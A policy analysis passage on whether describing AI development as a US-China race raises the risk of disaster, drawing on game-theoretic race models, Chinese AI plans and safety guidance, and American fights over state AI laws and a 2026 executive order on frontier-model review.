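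Katzke and Futerman start from two assumptions made by people who favour racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this. They argue that the dangers of war and loss of control are greatest under these assumptions. Even if the makers of such an AI controlled it, they could overpower the rest of their own government, so an American project might end the democracy it was supposed to protect. A country that takes all this into account should prefer that nobody, including itself, builds superintelligence. Even people who accept the assumptions should therefore see the situation as a trust dilemma, and those who reject them have no reason to race.

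The trust needed for mutual restraint depends heavily on the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman illustrate their argument with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for restraint alone. With those numbers, restraint is the better choice if the rival is more than one-ninth likely to hold back. That is why they think inspections could be "far from perfect" and still support a treaty. But they also describe a case in which the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America doesn't. In that position, a state that cared only about survival, and thought a Chinese superintelligence as bad as extinction, would build it. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too.

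They give that example before adding the dangers of war and concentrated power, which account for much of the difference. Even so, a reader can accept the trust dilemma and still think the necessary trust is out of reach. Critics of the China frame also face a problem, because the worse they say a race would be, the less trust restraint requires and the less damage hostile language can do by reducing trust. Hostile language matters most when leaders see the race as only somewhat worse than mutual restraint.

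### Whether the frame can change the game

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models a race in which countries' beliefs can change the kind of dilemma they face. Each country can develop AGI at a normal pace or speed up by neglecting risks. Speeding up makes a country more likely to be first, but if either does it, both face extra danger. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if a country expects to gain more by speeding up alone than it would lose from the extra danger. Otherwise, neither country has reason to speed up as long as it expects the other to keep to the normal pace.

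Suppose being first is worth 10 and being second is worth 6. Speeding up alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 per cent to 75 per cent, and the shared cost is 1.5. The gain from speeding up alone is a quarter of the difference between first and second place, or 1. This is less than the cost, so mutual restraint is stable. Now suppose officials come to believe that being second is worth only 2. The gain is then 2, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, although the technology is as dangerous as before.

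This is the strongest formal support for the critics. Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" implies that second place is worth very little, which gives officials who believe it an added reason to race. But defenders of the China frame can reply that if second place is worth 2, the frame has corrected a mistake, and the formula can't show whether second place is worth that little. Abraham and colleagues also don't ask where officials get their beliefs, and assume that both countries see the same benefits and risks.

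Other models give the shared danger little weight, and racing then follows almost automatically. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient", which plays a role similar to enmity. The formula has no term for disaster, so a country gains by speeding up even if the coefficient is zero. By contrast, another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), finds that including growing risks from misuse, proliferation and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

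People who see a prisoner's dilemma may therefore be making a factual judgement that nothing too terrible will happen to the winner. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect whoever builds superintelligence first to keep control of it, and an "extinction doctrine", whose supporters expect to lose control. The two groups largely agree about how fast AI will advance. Racing is tempting if the first group is right, because the winner's prize is enormous, but there is no prize if the second group is right. The title of a LessWrong essay, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, rejects the familiar argument that "we'd like to stop" but can't. Whether one agrees depends mostly on whether one expects the winner to keep control, which talking about China doesn't help anyone to judge.

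### Whether leaders use their leads

In the models so far, each side chooses once, but a country with a lead can decide month by month whether to use it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this kind of repeated choice with two companies, and Fudenberg and Koh say the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each company can race, slow down or stop at any time. Safety research advances at its own steady pace, and disaster becomes possible when the most capable AI gets ahead of it. The leading company can stop and wait for safety research to catch up, but its rival gains on it in the meantime.

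If the danger is low, the companies race. If it is high enough, racing forever isn't stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does. In between, they may race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the rival never stops racing, so a leader that slows down and lets it catch up then has to race. The leader's payoff is 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 it would get by racing from the start. If the leader expected the rival to slow down too after catching up, it would choose to let the rival catch up.

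In that middle range, a lead improves safety only if the leader trusts the follower. This is a reason to doubt that the United States would use a wider lead carefully while treating China as an enemy. Fudenberg and Koh also find that if safety research has fallen far behind, the leader doesn't wait for it, because it would lose too much by waiting. A lead may therefore be least likely to improve safety when AI is furthest beyond what people can control. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, which suggests that the two governments could help by funding it even if they never agreed to slow down.

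Information has opposite effects in different models. Armstrong and colleagues found that a race becomes more dangerous as teams learn more about their own and each other's capability. If two teams have enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 0.5, the risk is 75 per cent when neither knows even its own capability and 83 per cent when each knows both, because a team that sees a close rival cuts its precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint harder, because a company that can hide new models for long enough may break an understanding and build a large lead before its rival notices. Their model seems a better guide for governments that will be competing for years and can respond to what they learn. Armstrong and colleagues' model is more relevant to a final sprint in which nobody has time to respond.

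Most estimates of the American lead, including Anthropic's, are in months, and public comparisons cover released models, which may be behind companies' internal ones. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models restraint between a leading country and a follower. It treats a lead as time to respond, since the follower must close the gap before it can do anything decisive. A follower that relies little on copying the leader closes the gap faster. If China is that kind of follower, preventing theft and distillation would do less to preserve the American lead than Anthropic hopes.

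Anthropic is the best real example of a developer tying safety to its lead. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it dropped this pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues would predict, since in their model a developer with a rival close behind takes fewer precautions. It also fits Anthropic's argument that a lead lets a developer be more cautious. But the policy covers competitors from any country, so even if China were two years behind, Anthropic would have no significant lead if OpenAI were level with it.

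Anthropic's policy is one company's statement of what it will do, and it can change again. It doesn't show that Anthropic would pause if it had a big lead. A lead brings in customers and investment, so a company with a lead has more to lose by stopping.

Simulation games suggest another obstacle to using a lead for safety. Katzke and Futerman cite the late attacks by trailing states in Intelligence Rising, the role-playing game described earlier, as evidence that a rival may see a successful superintelligence as a threat to its existence. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a follower gets nothing from the leader's safe success when enmity is 1, and so has no reason to hold back while the leader spends extra time on safety. Katzke and Futerman add that China might refrain from attacking if it thought it could win, but only in a race so close that there would be no time to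 spare for safety. If they are right, a lead large enough to use for safety is also large enough to provoke an attack. The games are weak evidence for this, however, since the players knew they were in a game that was about to end.

### American companies race each other

Nearly all these models treat a country as one player. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race as one between two equal players, but notes that private companies and smaller states may also be taking part. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments decide how fast their companies go, which fits poorly with American policy in 2025. Roussel and colleagues point out that American presidents face elections every four years, so a party may put winning the next one ahead of what is best for the country.

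Adding competitors usually makes a race less safe. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with enmity of 1, capabilities between 0 and 0.5, and everyone fully informed, the risk of disaster is 83 per cent with two teams and 92 per cent with five, because the leader's nearest rival is likely to be closer behind when there are more teams. Research cited in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly finds that dividing an industry's resources among more developers shifts them towards speed.

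The lead in Armstrong and colleagues' formula is the gap between the top team and the second, whichever country the second is from. Armstrong and colleagues mention that enmity could differ between teams but don't work out the consequences. If enmity did differ, the leader's safety would depend on whichever rival had the strongest incentive to undercut it by taking fewer precautions. Suppose that the leading American company is 0.1 ahead of an American rival, with enmity of 0.25 between them, and 0.3 ahead of a Chinese one, with enmity of 0.5. The American rival would overtake if the leader's safety level rose above 0.4, and the Chinese rival if it rose above 0.6. The leader therefore chooses 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60 per cent. Chip controls that put the Chinese company further behind wouldn't reduce the risk in this example.

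A law requiring both American companies to keep their safety level at 0.6 would stop the American rival from undercutting the leader, and the Chinese company would still gain nothing by overtaking. The risk would fall to 40 per cent without giving China a better chance of winning. Opponents of American safety rules are right, in this example, that competition with China limits how strict a law can be, because the Chinese company would overtake if the required level were 0.7. But those who argue that any delay hands the race to China overlook the room for a less strict law.

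That room shrinks as enmity between the countries grows. If Chinese enmity rose to 1 and the lead stayed the same, the Chinese company would overtake the leader whenever the leader's safety level went above 0.3. To stay ahead, the leader would have to be even less careful than competition with its American rival had already made it, and the law setting safety at 0.6 would make it lose the race to the Chinese company.

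## Whether China is racing, and how it reads American rhetoric

In the race models, the danger depends partly on how much the follower would mind the leader winning, and on how the follower responds. Applying these models to China requires knowing what the Chinese state is trying to build and whether American rhetoric affects that. China certainly competes with the United States in AI. Its government invests in chips, models and consumer products, and it wants other countries to adopt its ideas about governance. The narrower dispute is over whether the Chinese state is trying to reach AGI before the United States does.

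### What the plans ask for

The AI+ Initiative is China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, and according to Transformer it doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It is modelled on Internet+, a 2015 programme for spreading the internet through the economy, and aims to get industries to adopt AI, above all to help growth and cope with demographic problems. The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, does mention AGI. It says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but sets no date, budget or method for doing so. The phrase may also sound more ambitious in English than in Chinese, because the Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and suggests a tool that is useful in many industries.

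Chinese officials usually compare AI to earlier technologies that changed the whole economy. The National Development and Reform Commission, the top economic planning body, compared it in the *People's Daily* to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Xi Jinping also mentioned the steam engine and electricity at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026, according to The Nation Thailand's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (2026). Matt Sheehan, a Carnegie Endowment researcher, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now.

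The state also hasn't pooled the country's computing power, which Transformer considers necessary for any serious state-led attempt at AGI. In January 2026, Xi told ministers to take a "whole-of-nation" approach to the bottlenecks holding back Chinese technology. But he warned provincial governments against reckless spending, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* (2026). Earlier spending had left machines in national data centres idle, and the authorities have begun selling the surplus capacity. A government short of chips and racing to build AGI would probably want that capacity for itself, although some of the machines may be too old or too scattered to train a leading model.

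Comparisons of investment are weaker evidence of what the Chinese state is doing than people often assume. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone has put into OpenAI. Gilad Abiri's figures for private investment in 2024 show an even wider gap, but they exclude government money, which would pay for a state project. Zhipu is also a small company, whereas Alibaba can build data centres out of its own revenue. The supply of chips is a better guide, because a state project would need them whoever paid. If the estimate of Huawei's output that Anthropic cites is right, China has few chips for such a project.

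A secret Chinese project to build superintelligence wouldn't appear in a published plan. Rendall and colleagues allow for this when they write that China isn't obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public". They also don't see the secrecy and technology controls that characterised the nuclear arms race. Such a project would be difficult to hide, since it would need a large share of China's best chips, a lot of electricity and many well-known engineers.

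### Companies that want AGI

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, describes a meeting in Tokyo where an AI expert from a leading Chinese university said that the big companies were pursuing AGI, but that the idea drove neither Party policy nor the investments of private entrepreneurs and local governments. Hundreds of smaller companies need revenue soon, and many work on "embodied" AI, such as robots for factories. Kulacki doesn't name the expert, and a Chinese scholar at a meeting on easing rivalry has some reason to describe Beijing's aims as modest, but the account fits the published plans.

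American companies also want AGI, and that doesn't show that Washington is racing. But the Chinese government has more power over its companies than Washington does. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor who studies Chinese regulation, argued in 2022 that Beijing had used its crackdown on internet platforms to push the big technology companies towards AI and driverless cars. If the Party decided it wanted AGI first, it could start quickly by turning to companies that already build strong models. The lack of a state race in 2026 therefore gives only limited reassurance about 2028.

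Prominent Chinese scientists also disagree with the usual view in Washington and Silicon Valley that AGI will come from training ever larger language models on more chips. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts this, and he and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think that real AGI must be able to act in the physical world. If they are right, robots in factories could be a path to AGI, and Americans who count only data centres would miss it. However, the published plans give economic reasons for putting AI into factories, and those reasons would be enough without AGI.

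Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, attributes the difference to China's circumstances. Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips and less money, so betting everything on scale wouldn't make sense for them, while China's factories and industrial data make it well suited to spreading AI widely. Supporters of chip controls could use this explanation. If Chinese companies lack the means to race, the controls may be one reason there is no race, and loosening them could start one. Critics of the China frame tend to treat China's priorities as a choice. The evidence so far fits both accounts, because China has never had plentiful chips while AGI has looked close.

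### Race language in Chinese

Chinese leaders also use competitive language about AI. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group, that China should "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies. In February 2025 the computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in the *People's Daily* that AI was the "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers". That April, Xi called AI a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software.

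*Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites these statements as evidence that Party leaders present AI as a zero-sum contest for national survival. The quotations don't support a claim that strong. Gao was writing as a scientist, though in the Party's main newspaper, and the official headline on Xi's 2025 speech also included an instruction to officials to concentrate on applications. Because America has cut China off from the best chips, China would want to make its own whether or not it expected AGI.

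China's armed forces also compete with America's. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the People's Liberation Army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. This is dangerous because commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations. But an army can pursue faster decisions with today's models, so this goal isn't evidence of a race to AGI.

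Washington's allegation that Chinese companies copy American models on an industrial scale is also ambiguous evidence of a state race. Copying shows that Chinese developers want to stay near the frontier cheaply. That suits a company that wants a good product, but copying is a poor way for a state to get there first, because it depends on someone else being ahead. The allegation would be stronger evidence if government agencies had organised the copying or passed the results to a state laboratory.

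AI did get more attention from Chinese leaders in 2026. The Five-Year Plan briefly mentioned AGI. In July, Xi went to the World AI Conference for the first time since China began hosting it in 2018 (Khaliq, 2026, *China’s Xi calls for ‘secure, controllable’ AI as competition with US grows*). Officials said that the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) used in China each day had risen more than 1,000-fold in two years (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026, *China’s Xi says no country should dominate AI*). That is growth in the use of AI, which was the aim of the AI+ Initiative. The same article quotes an analyst, Poe Zhao, who thinks the United States still clearly leads in advanced chips and the most expensive kinds of model development.

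Officials would make the same speeches if they only wanted more productive factories, so the table below lists developments that would be better evidence that the state is racing.

| Where to look | What was visible in 2026 | What would point to a state race to AGI |
|---|---|---|
| National plans | A promise to "explore" paths to AGI | A deadline, a budget or a named AGI project |
| Computing power | Spread among companies and local governments, with some capacity idle | Officials moving chips from other users to one or two developers |
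| Openness | Many leading developers publish their models' weights | Developers stop publishing on official orders, and researchers need permission to travel |
| Companies | Hundreds compete for customers | The state merges the leading laboratories or directs their research |
| Safety rules | Companies must register and test public services | Officials exempt the most powerful models to speed them up |

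Some of these developments could have other explanations. A company may stop publishing its weights to make more money, and a government may restrict travel because it fears foreigners will recruit its scientists. Moving scarce chips from paying customers to one laboratory would be the hardest to explain otherwise, since it would hurt the wider use of AI that China's plans are meant to promote.

### What Chinese advocates of safety report

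In Shanghai in July 2025, Samm Sacks heard that the opening line of the AI Action Plan had made things very hard for Chinese advocates of guardrails. This remark is the most direct evidence that American rhetoric affects Chinese policy.

This is plausible because someone in Beijing who proposes delaying a model for more tests has to answer the same objection Americans raise about China, that the rival won't wait. Opponents of the tests can support that objection by quoting the Action Plan, an official American document. But the remark is second-hand and anonymous, and it doesn't identify a rule that failed or an official who changed his mind. People who argue for tests could also still succeed, even if their argument has become harder to make.

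Xiao, of Tsinghua University, expects the race narrative to have a similar effect on governments. Xiao also thinks the narrative misdescribes AI, whose supply chains, researchers and open-source projects still cross borders. The expectation about governments is reasonable, but *Beyond the AI Race* contains no case in which a Chinese agency dropped a safety measure because of something an American said.

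Other Chinese scholars seem to pay more attention to what Washington does than to what it says. In November 2026, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for their third summit of the year. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, who called it their friendliest meeting that year but said it clearly wouldn't alter America's choice to engage in strategic competition. If Chinese scholars and officials discount friendly words this much, they may also discount hostile ones.

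### Whether rivalry loosens Chinese rules

The best-documented case of China relaxing its AI rules is from July 2023, when regulators issued interim measures on generative AI. An earlier draft would have required a licence for every service before release and made companies responsible for the truth of their models' output. The final version dropped both requirements. Companies still had to register their algorithms, undergo security assessments and follow "core socialist values", but Reuters called the result "far less onerous", according to Abiri.

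Abiri argues that this was a Chinese version of the Regulation Sacrifice, in which Beijing promotes responsible AI abroad but keeps its rules at home flexible enough for Chinese developers to keep moving fast. He also cites Zhang, who argues that China's strategically lenient approach may give its AI companies a short-term advantage over European and American ones.

Neither establishes that American rhetoric caused the change. Abiri notes that Beijing's internal deliberations are closed, so scholars have to infer intentions from public statements and successive versions of the rules. Regulators also had ordinary reasons to drop the requirement about truth, since no developer can guarantee that a language model will always be right. The final measures came two years before the Action Plan. They came eight months after ChatGPT, whose release could have convinced Chinese officials that their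 companies were behind even without American rhetoric. Zhang argues that leniency might help Chinese companies compete. This is good evidence that regulators have rivalry with other countries in mind, but that rivalry would have existed however Americans described it.

The change may also have had little effect on misuse and loss of control. Abiri describes it as narrow, since the rules on content and security stayed, and the regulators' main worry was what chatbots would tell the public. The measures apply only to products for the public, so they don't cover a powerful model that a company trains and uses only internally. Even strict enforcement therefore wouldn't do much to restrain a secret race.

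Critics of the China frame are partly right, in that leniency in each country gives people in the other an argument for more of it. American opponents of regulation can cite Zhang to show that Beijing goes easy on its companies, and their Chinese counterparts can cite Washington's decision to drop Biden's order, even if neither group believes the other country is racing to AGI.

### Words and chip controls

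American chip controls probably affect Chinese behaviour more than American speeches do. The broad controls of October 2022 came almost three years before the Action Plan and, unlike a speech, limited which chips Chinese companies could buy. The companies stockpiled chips, rented foreign computing power and worked harder on making their own chips. Kulacki reports an argument that such restrictions sped up China's technological development by forcing the country to be self-reliant, though he admits that nobody can know how its technology would have developed without them.

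Chinese officials have also complained mostly about American actions rather than rhetoric. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony by forming exclusive clubs, obstructing other countries' development and putting up technological barriers. Xi's demand that China master advanced chips also fits this pattern, since Washington had stopped their sale to China.

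The Shenzhen summit of November 2026 came close to separating the effects of American rhetoric from those of American controls, because the rhetoric was unusually warm while the controls got tighter. In the week of the summit, Washington further limited chip sales and cracked down on Chinese companies that rent computing power in other countries, according to The Standard's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI*. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides couldn't settle the dispute. When the leaders met on 19 November, Trump called Xi his friend. Beijing hadn't yet retaliated, and the Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI. NDTV's sources thought Xi was relying on his relationship with Trump to prevent more controls. Friendly words may have helped contain the dispute without removing its cause, but this is only one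 case, and both leaders also had a trade truce to protect.

The critics can reply that words affect how Beijing interprets the controls. Chinese leaders might see a limited measure if Washington said only that it wanted to keep certain chips out of weapons, but if it also says that it wants global dominance, they have more reason to think that it means to hold back their whole economy. Xi objects to the justification as well as to the restrictions. In his speech to the World AI Conference, he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). The effects of words and controls are also hard to separate because the China frame helped bring about the controls. The critics' claim is plausible, but there is little evidence for the part that concerns words alone.

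### China's rules on misuse and loss of control

China's government has published more about loss of control than one might expect if it were racing at any cost. In September 2024 a national committee on cybersecurity standards released the AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists dangers of AI and ways to handle them. The dangers include AI that could help people without expertise design or acquire nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that acquires resources, copies itself and tries to take power from humans. A second version, released in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Earlier that year, Siddiqui and colleagues had found that Chinese documents said much less about this danger than American ones.

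The framework is guidance, so companies can legally ignore it. Anthropic found that few top Chinese developers had published safety test results by 2025, which suggests that they hadn't yet done much to follow such guidance. They could have tested without publishing, though, and Chinese regulators already see test results that the public doesn't.

Xi himself has warned about AI's risks. In the 2025 speech about mastering chips, he also told the Politburo to prepare for "unprecedented risks and challenges". At the World AI Conference the next year, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early-warning systems and emergency responses, and compared AI to a powerful horse that needs a rider. He called for human control again at the White House that September, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

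In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes this from Xinhua, China's state news agency. It also reports American Treasury secretary Scott Bessent's claim that both leaders wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions, although VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The two governments also use different terms for the technology. The White House said in September that the leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Xinhua's quotation still refers to AI.

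There are reasons not to read too much into Xi's phrase. China's 2023 interim measures show that its regulators also want to control AI's political content, so an official could sincerely ask for "controllable" AI out of worry about dissent rather than about losing control of the technology. Elif Davutoğlu, in *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race*, interprets China's cooperative language as a way to win influence over global rules and make its state-led model look legitimate. On the day he met Trump, Xi also told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI and the digital economy were engines of growth and asked them to encourage "the broad application of AI" (Xi 2026, *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*).

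Xi's policies also conflict. At the World AI Conference he asked countries to encourage both open-source AI and human control. Open models make AI cheaper for poorer countries and help Chinese companies win users abroad, but once a company has published a model's weights, nobody can take them back from a criminal who has removed the safeguards. A government that took misuse as seriously as the framework suggests would have to decide which models are too dangerous to publish. Xi didn't say in his speech how he would decide that.

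Even if the phrase is partly diplomacy, it could help Chinese advocates of guardrails, because in a one-party state an official who wants stricter tests has a stronger case if he can quote the top leader asking for human control. Xi kept asking for it through 2025 and 2026 while American politicians talked about winning. American rhetoric may have made the advocates' work harder, as the participant in Shanghai said, but it hasn't removed the subject from Chinese politics.

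### What better evidence would look like

Nearly everything known about how Chinese officials interpret American rhetoric comes from the impressions of a few people. Most of them speak English, attend international meetings and favour cooperation, so they aren't typical of the officials who decide how strictly to regulate Chinese companies. Officials who favour speed might say that they ignore American speeches or that they often quote them.

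Researchers could count how often Chinese-language texts from ministries, state media and companies describe AI as a contest, and see whether the count rises after American statements made without new controls, and after new controls introduced without much talk. The Action Plan would be a good place to start, if they accounted for the chip decisions made that summer. The preprint described earlier did something like this for the whole relationship by scoring official American and Chinese statements, but a version limited to AI would be more useful here.

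Draft regulations are another source of evidence. If Chinese regulators weakened a proposed test for biological misuse soon after a hostile American announcement, and companies' comments on the draft cited that announcement, the case that American rhetoric affects Chinese policy would be much stronger than it is now. Interviews could also help if researchers asked people on both sides of the debate over a particular Chinese rule what had changed their minds, and checked the answers against the dates of the drafts. They could start by asking the participant in Shanghai which guardrail he or she had been arguing for.

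## AI rules passed and blocked in China's name

The American record is easier to check than the Chinese one because drafts leak, legislators vote in public and presidents explain their decisions to reporters. Since 2022, politicians, officials and companies have cited China to argue both for and against AI rules, and the side citing it has often lost.

### Testing bills and state laws

California's AI testing bill, SB 1047, would have applied to developers that spent more than $100 million on training a model. They would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as a biological attack, so the bill covered both misuse and loss of control. Andreessen Horowitz's website warned that the bill would help China, but California's legislature passed it in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a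 month later.

Newsom's veto message didn't mention China. He objected that the bill singled out the largest models and might give the public false confidence while smaller, specialised ones did harm. He also pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, which gives a governor reason to worry about them moving to Texas, regardless of competition with China. The warnings about China may have added to the unease around the bill, but nothing Newsom wrote shows this. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, a lighter law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

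The argument about China was much less successful in the fight over a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* records supporters' warnings that the United States would lose the AI arms race without it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin exaggerates senators' opposition, because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. The compromise failed when Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, withdrew her support over protections for children and for musicians whose voices AI can copy. Many Republican governors also objected to losing their powers. These opponents could have agreed with Cruz about China and still opposed the moratorium, because they cared more about other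 issues.

Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. In an executive order on 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* describes this as an attempt to curb state rules in the name of national and economic security. The order's supporters also had a reason unrelated to China, since companies dislike complying with fifty sets of rules. A president can't repeal state laws, so Trump could only discourage states from passing or enforcing them.

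Later that month, New York Governor Kathy Hochul nevertheless signed the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. She first got legislators to weaken the bill, which brought it close to SB 53. The political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz had already announced that it would oppose the congressional campaign of the law's sponsor, Alex Bores. Legislators in other states also continued to work on AI bills. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that independent bodies approved by the state should assess developers' safety work, and Illinois legislators took up SB 315.

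The China frame has not stopped states from passing AI laws. Those laws are light, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. The frame may partly explain this, but the companies that wanted light laws would have wanted them anyway.

### The order Trump pulled

Fear of an American model, Anthropic's Mythos, led to the executive order that Trump was due to sign on 21 May 2026. Mythos was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software that Anthropic released it only to selected organisations. In April, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and outgoing Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about it (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*).

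Gizmodo published a leaked draft of the order in full. Most of it told federal agencies to protect their own networks, hire cybersecurity staff and help companies find and patch software flaws. Companies were mainly worried about Section 3, which set up a voluntary review of frontier models. The review had these steps:

1. Agencies would design classified tests of how good AI models were at cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying, would decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model".
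2. A developer could ask the government whether a model it was building met that standard.
3. If so, the developer could give the government access for up to 90 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government would choose those partners together, so that operators of power grids, banks and the like could repair their systems before attackers had the same tools.

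The draft also stated that nothing in Section 3 authorised any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, had suggested a much stricter system, similar to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly rebuked him, saying the president was not in the business of "picking winners and losers".

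Officials had negotiated the executive order for weeks, and Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported it. David Sacks had left his White House post in March but still attended briefings. Kahn (2026) writes in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Sacks reportedly indicated early that week that he wouldn't oppose the order's voluntary review. He then called Trump and reportedly argued that voluntary review would become licensing in practice, slow American developers and hand China the lead, and that a later administration could make it compulsory. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk also spoke to Trump, although Musk publicly disputed having pressed him to shelve the order, as PYMNTS reported. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. Some executives were already flying to Washington, according to Frazier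 and Rozenshtein (2026) in *AI Governance by Phone Call*.

Trump told reporters he hadn't liked certain aspects of the AI executive order. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, and he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". He also talked about the jobs AI was bringing and said the order "could have been a blocker", according to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026).

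Trump gave the lead over China as his reason for stopping the order on the day he stopped it, which presidents rarely do with a safety measure. But people close to the decision gave other reasons as well. A source in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said Trump "just hates regulation" and the order was "just something doomers wanted". Some of Nextgov's sources said several chief executives couldn't come to the ceremony. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies had been fighting over who would test models, and a source in the technology industry questioned why the Treasury had a leading role. Sacks's fear of licensing didn't depend on China either, because a company might dislike licensing even if there were no Chinese AI.

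Trump also had political reasons to sign. More than 60 of his supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had just urged him to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict AI rules, 79 per cent of Republican voters favoured government testing. Trump evidently gave more weight to Sacks's advice that morning, but he signed the order twelve days later.

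### The two texts

The table compares the leaked draft with the signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). This is close to a before-and-after test, because the same president considered nearly the same text twice, first just after Sacks had warned him about China and again after officials had had time to respond.

| Provision | Draft, May 2026 | Signed order, 2 June 2026 |
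|---|---|---|
| Government access before release to partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Taking part | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Ban on mandatory licensing | Yes | Yes, in the same words |
| What the tests measure | Cyber capabilities | Cyber capabilities |
| Who decides which models are covered | Director of the NSA | Director of the NSA |
| Commerce Department's part | Consulted through its standards agency | Consulted through the secretary, then the standards agency |
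| Mentions of China by name | None | None |

The other differences are stylistic. Reporters and insiders have described a bigger change. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) calls the May version stricter, and its source credits Sacks with securing the shorter window and keeping the framework voluntary. According to the same report, he and another adviser pushed for the language against mandatory licensing. But that language was already in the leaked draft, so Sacks either got it in earlier or helped stop officials who wanted mandatory review from taking it out.

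Lobbyists and lawyers who compared the two versions thought that little had changed. The lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), quotes Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to JD Vance, who thought that Sacks perhaps succeeded in delaying the order but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway". The law firm Arnold & Porter also concluded in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) that the core of the order, including classified review, "survived intact".

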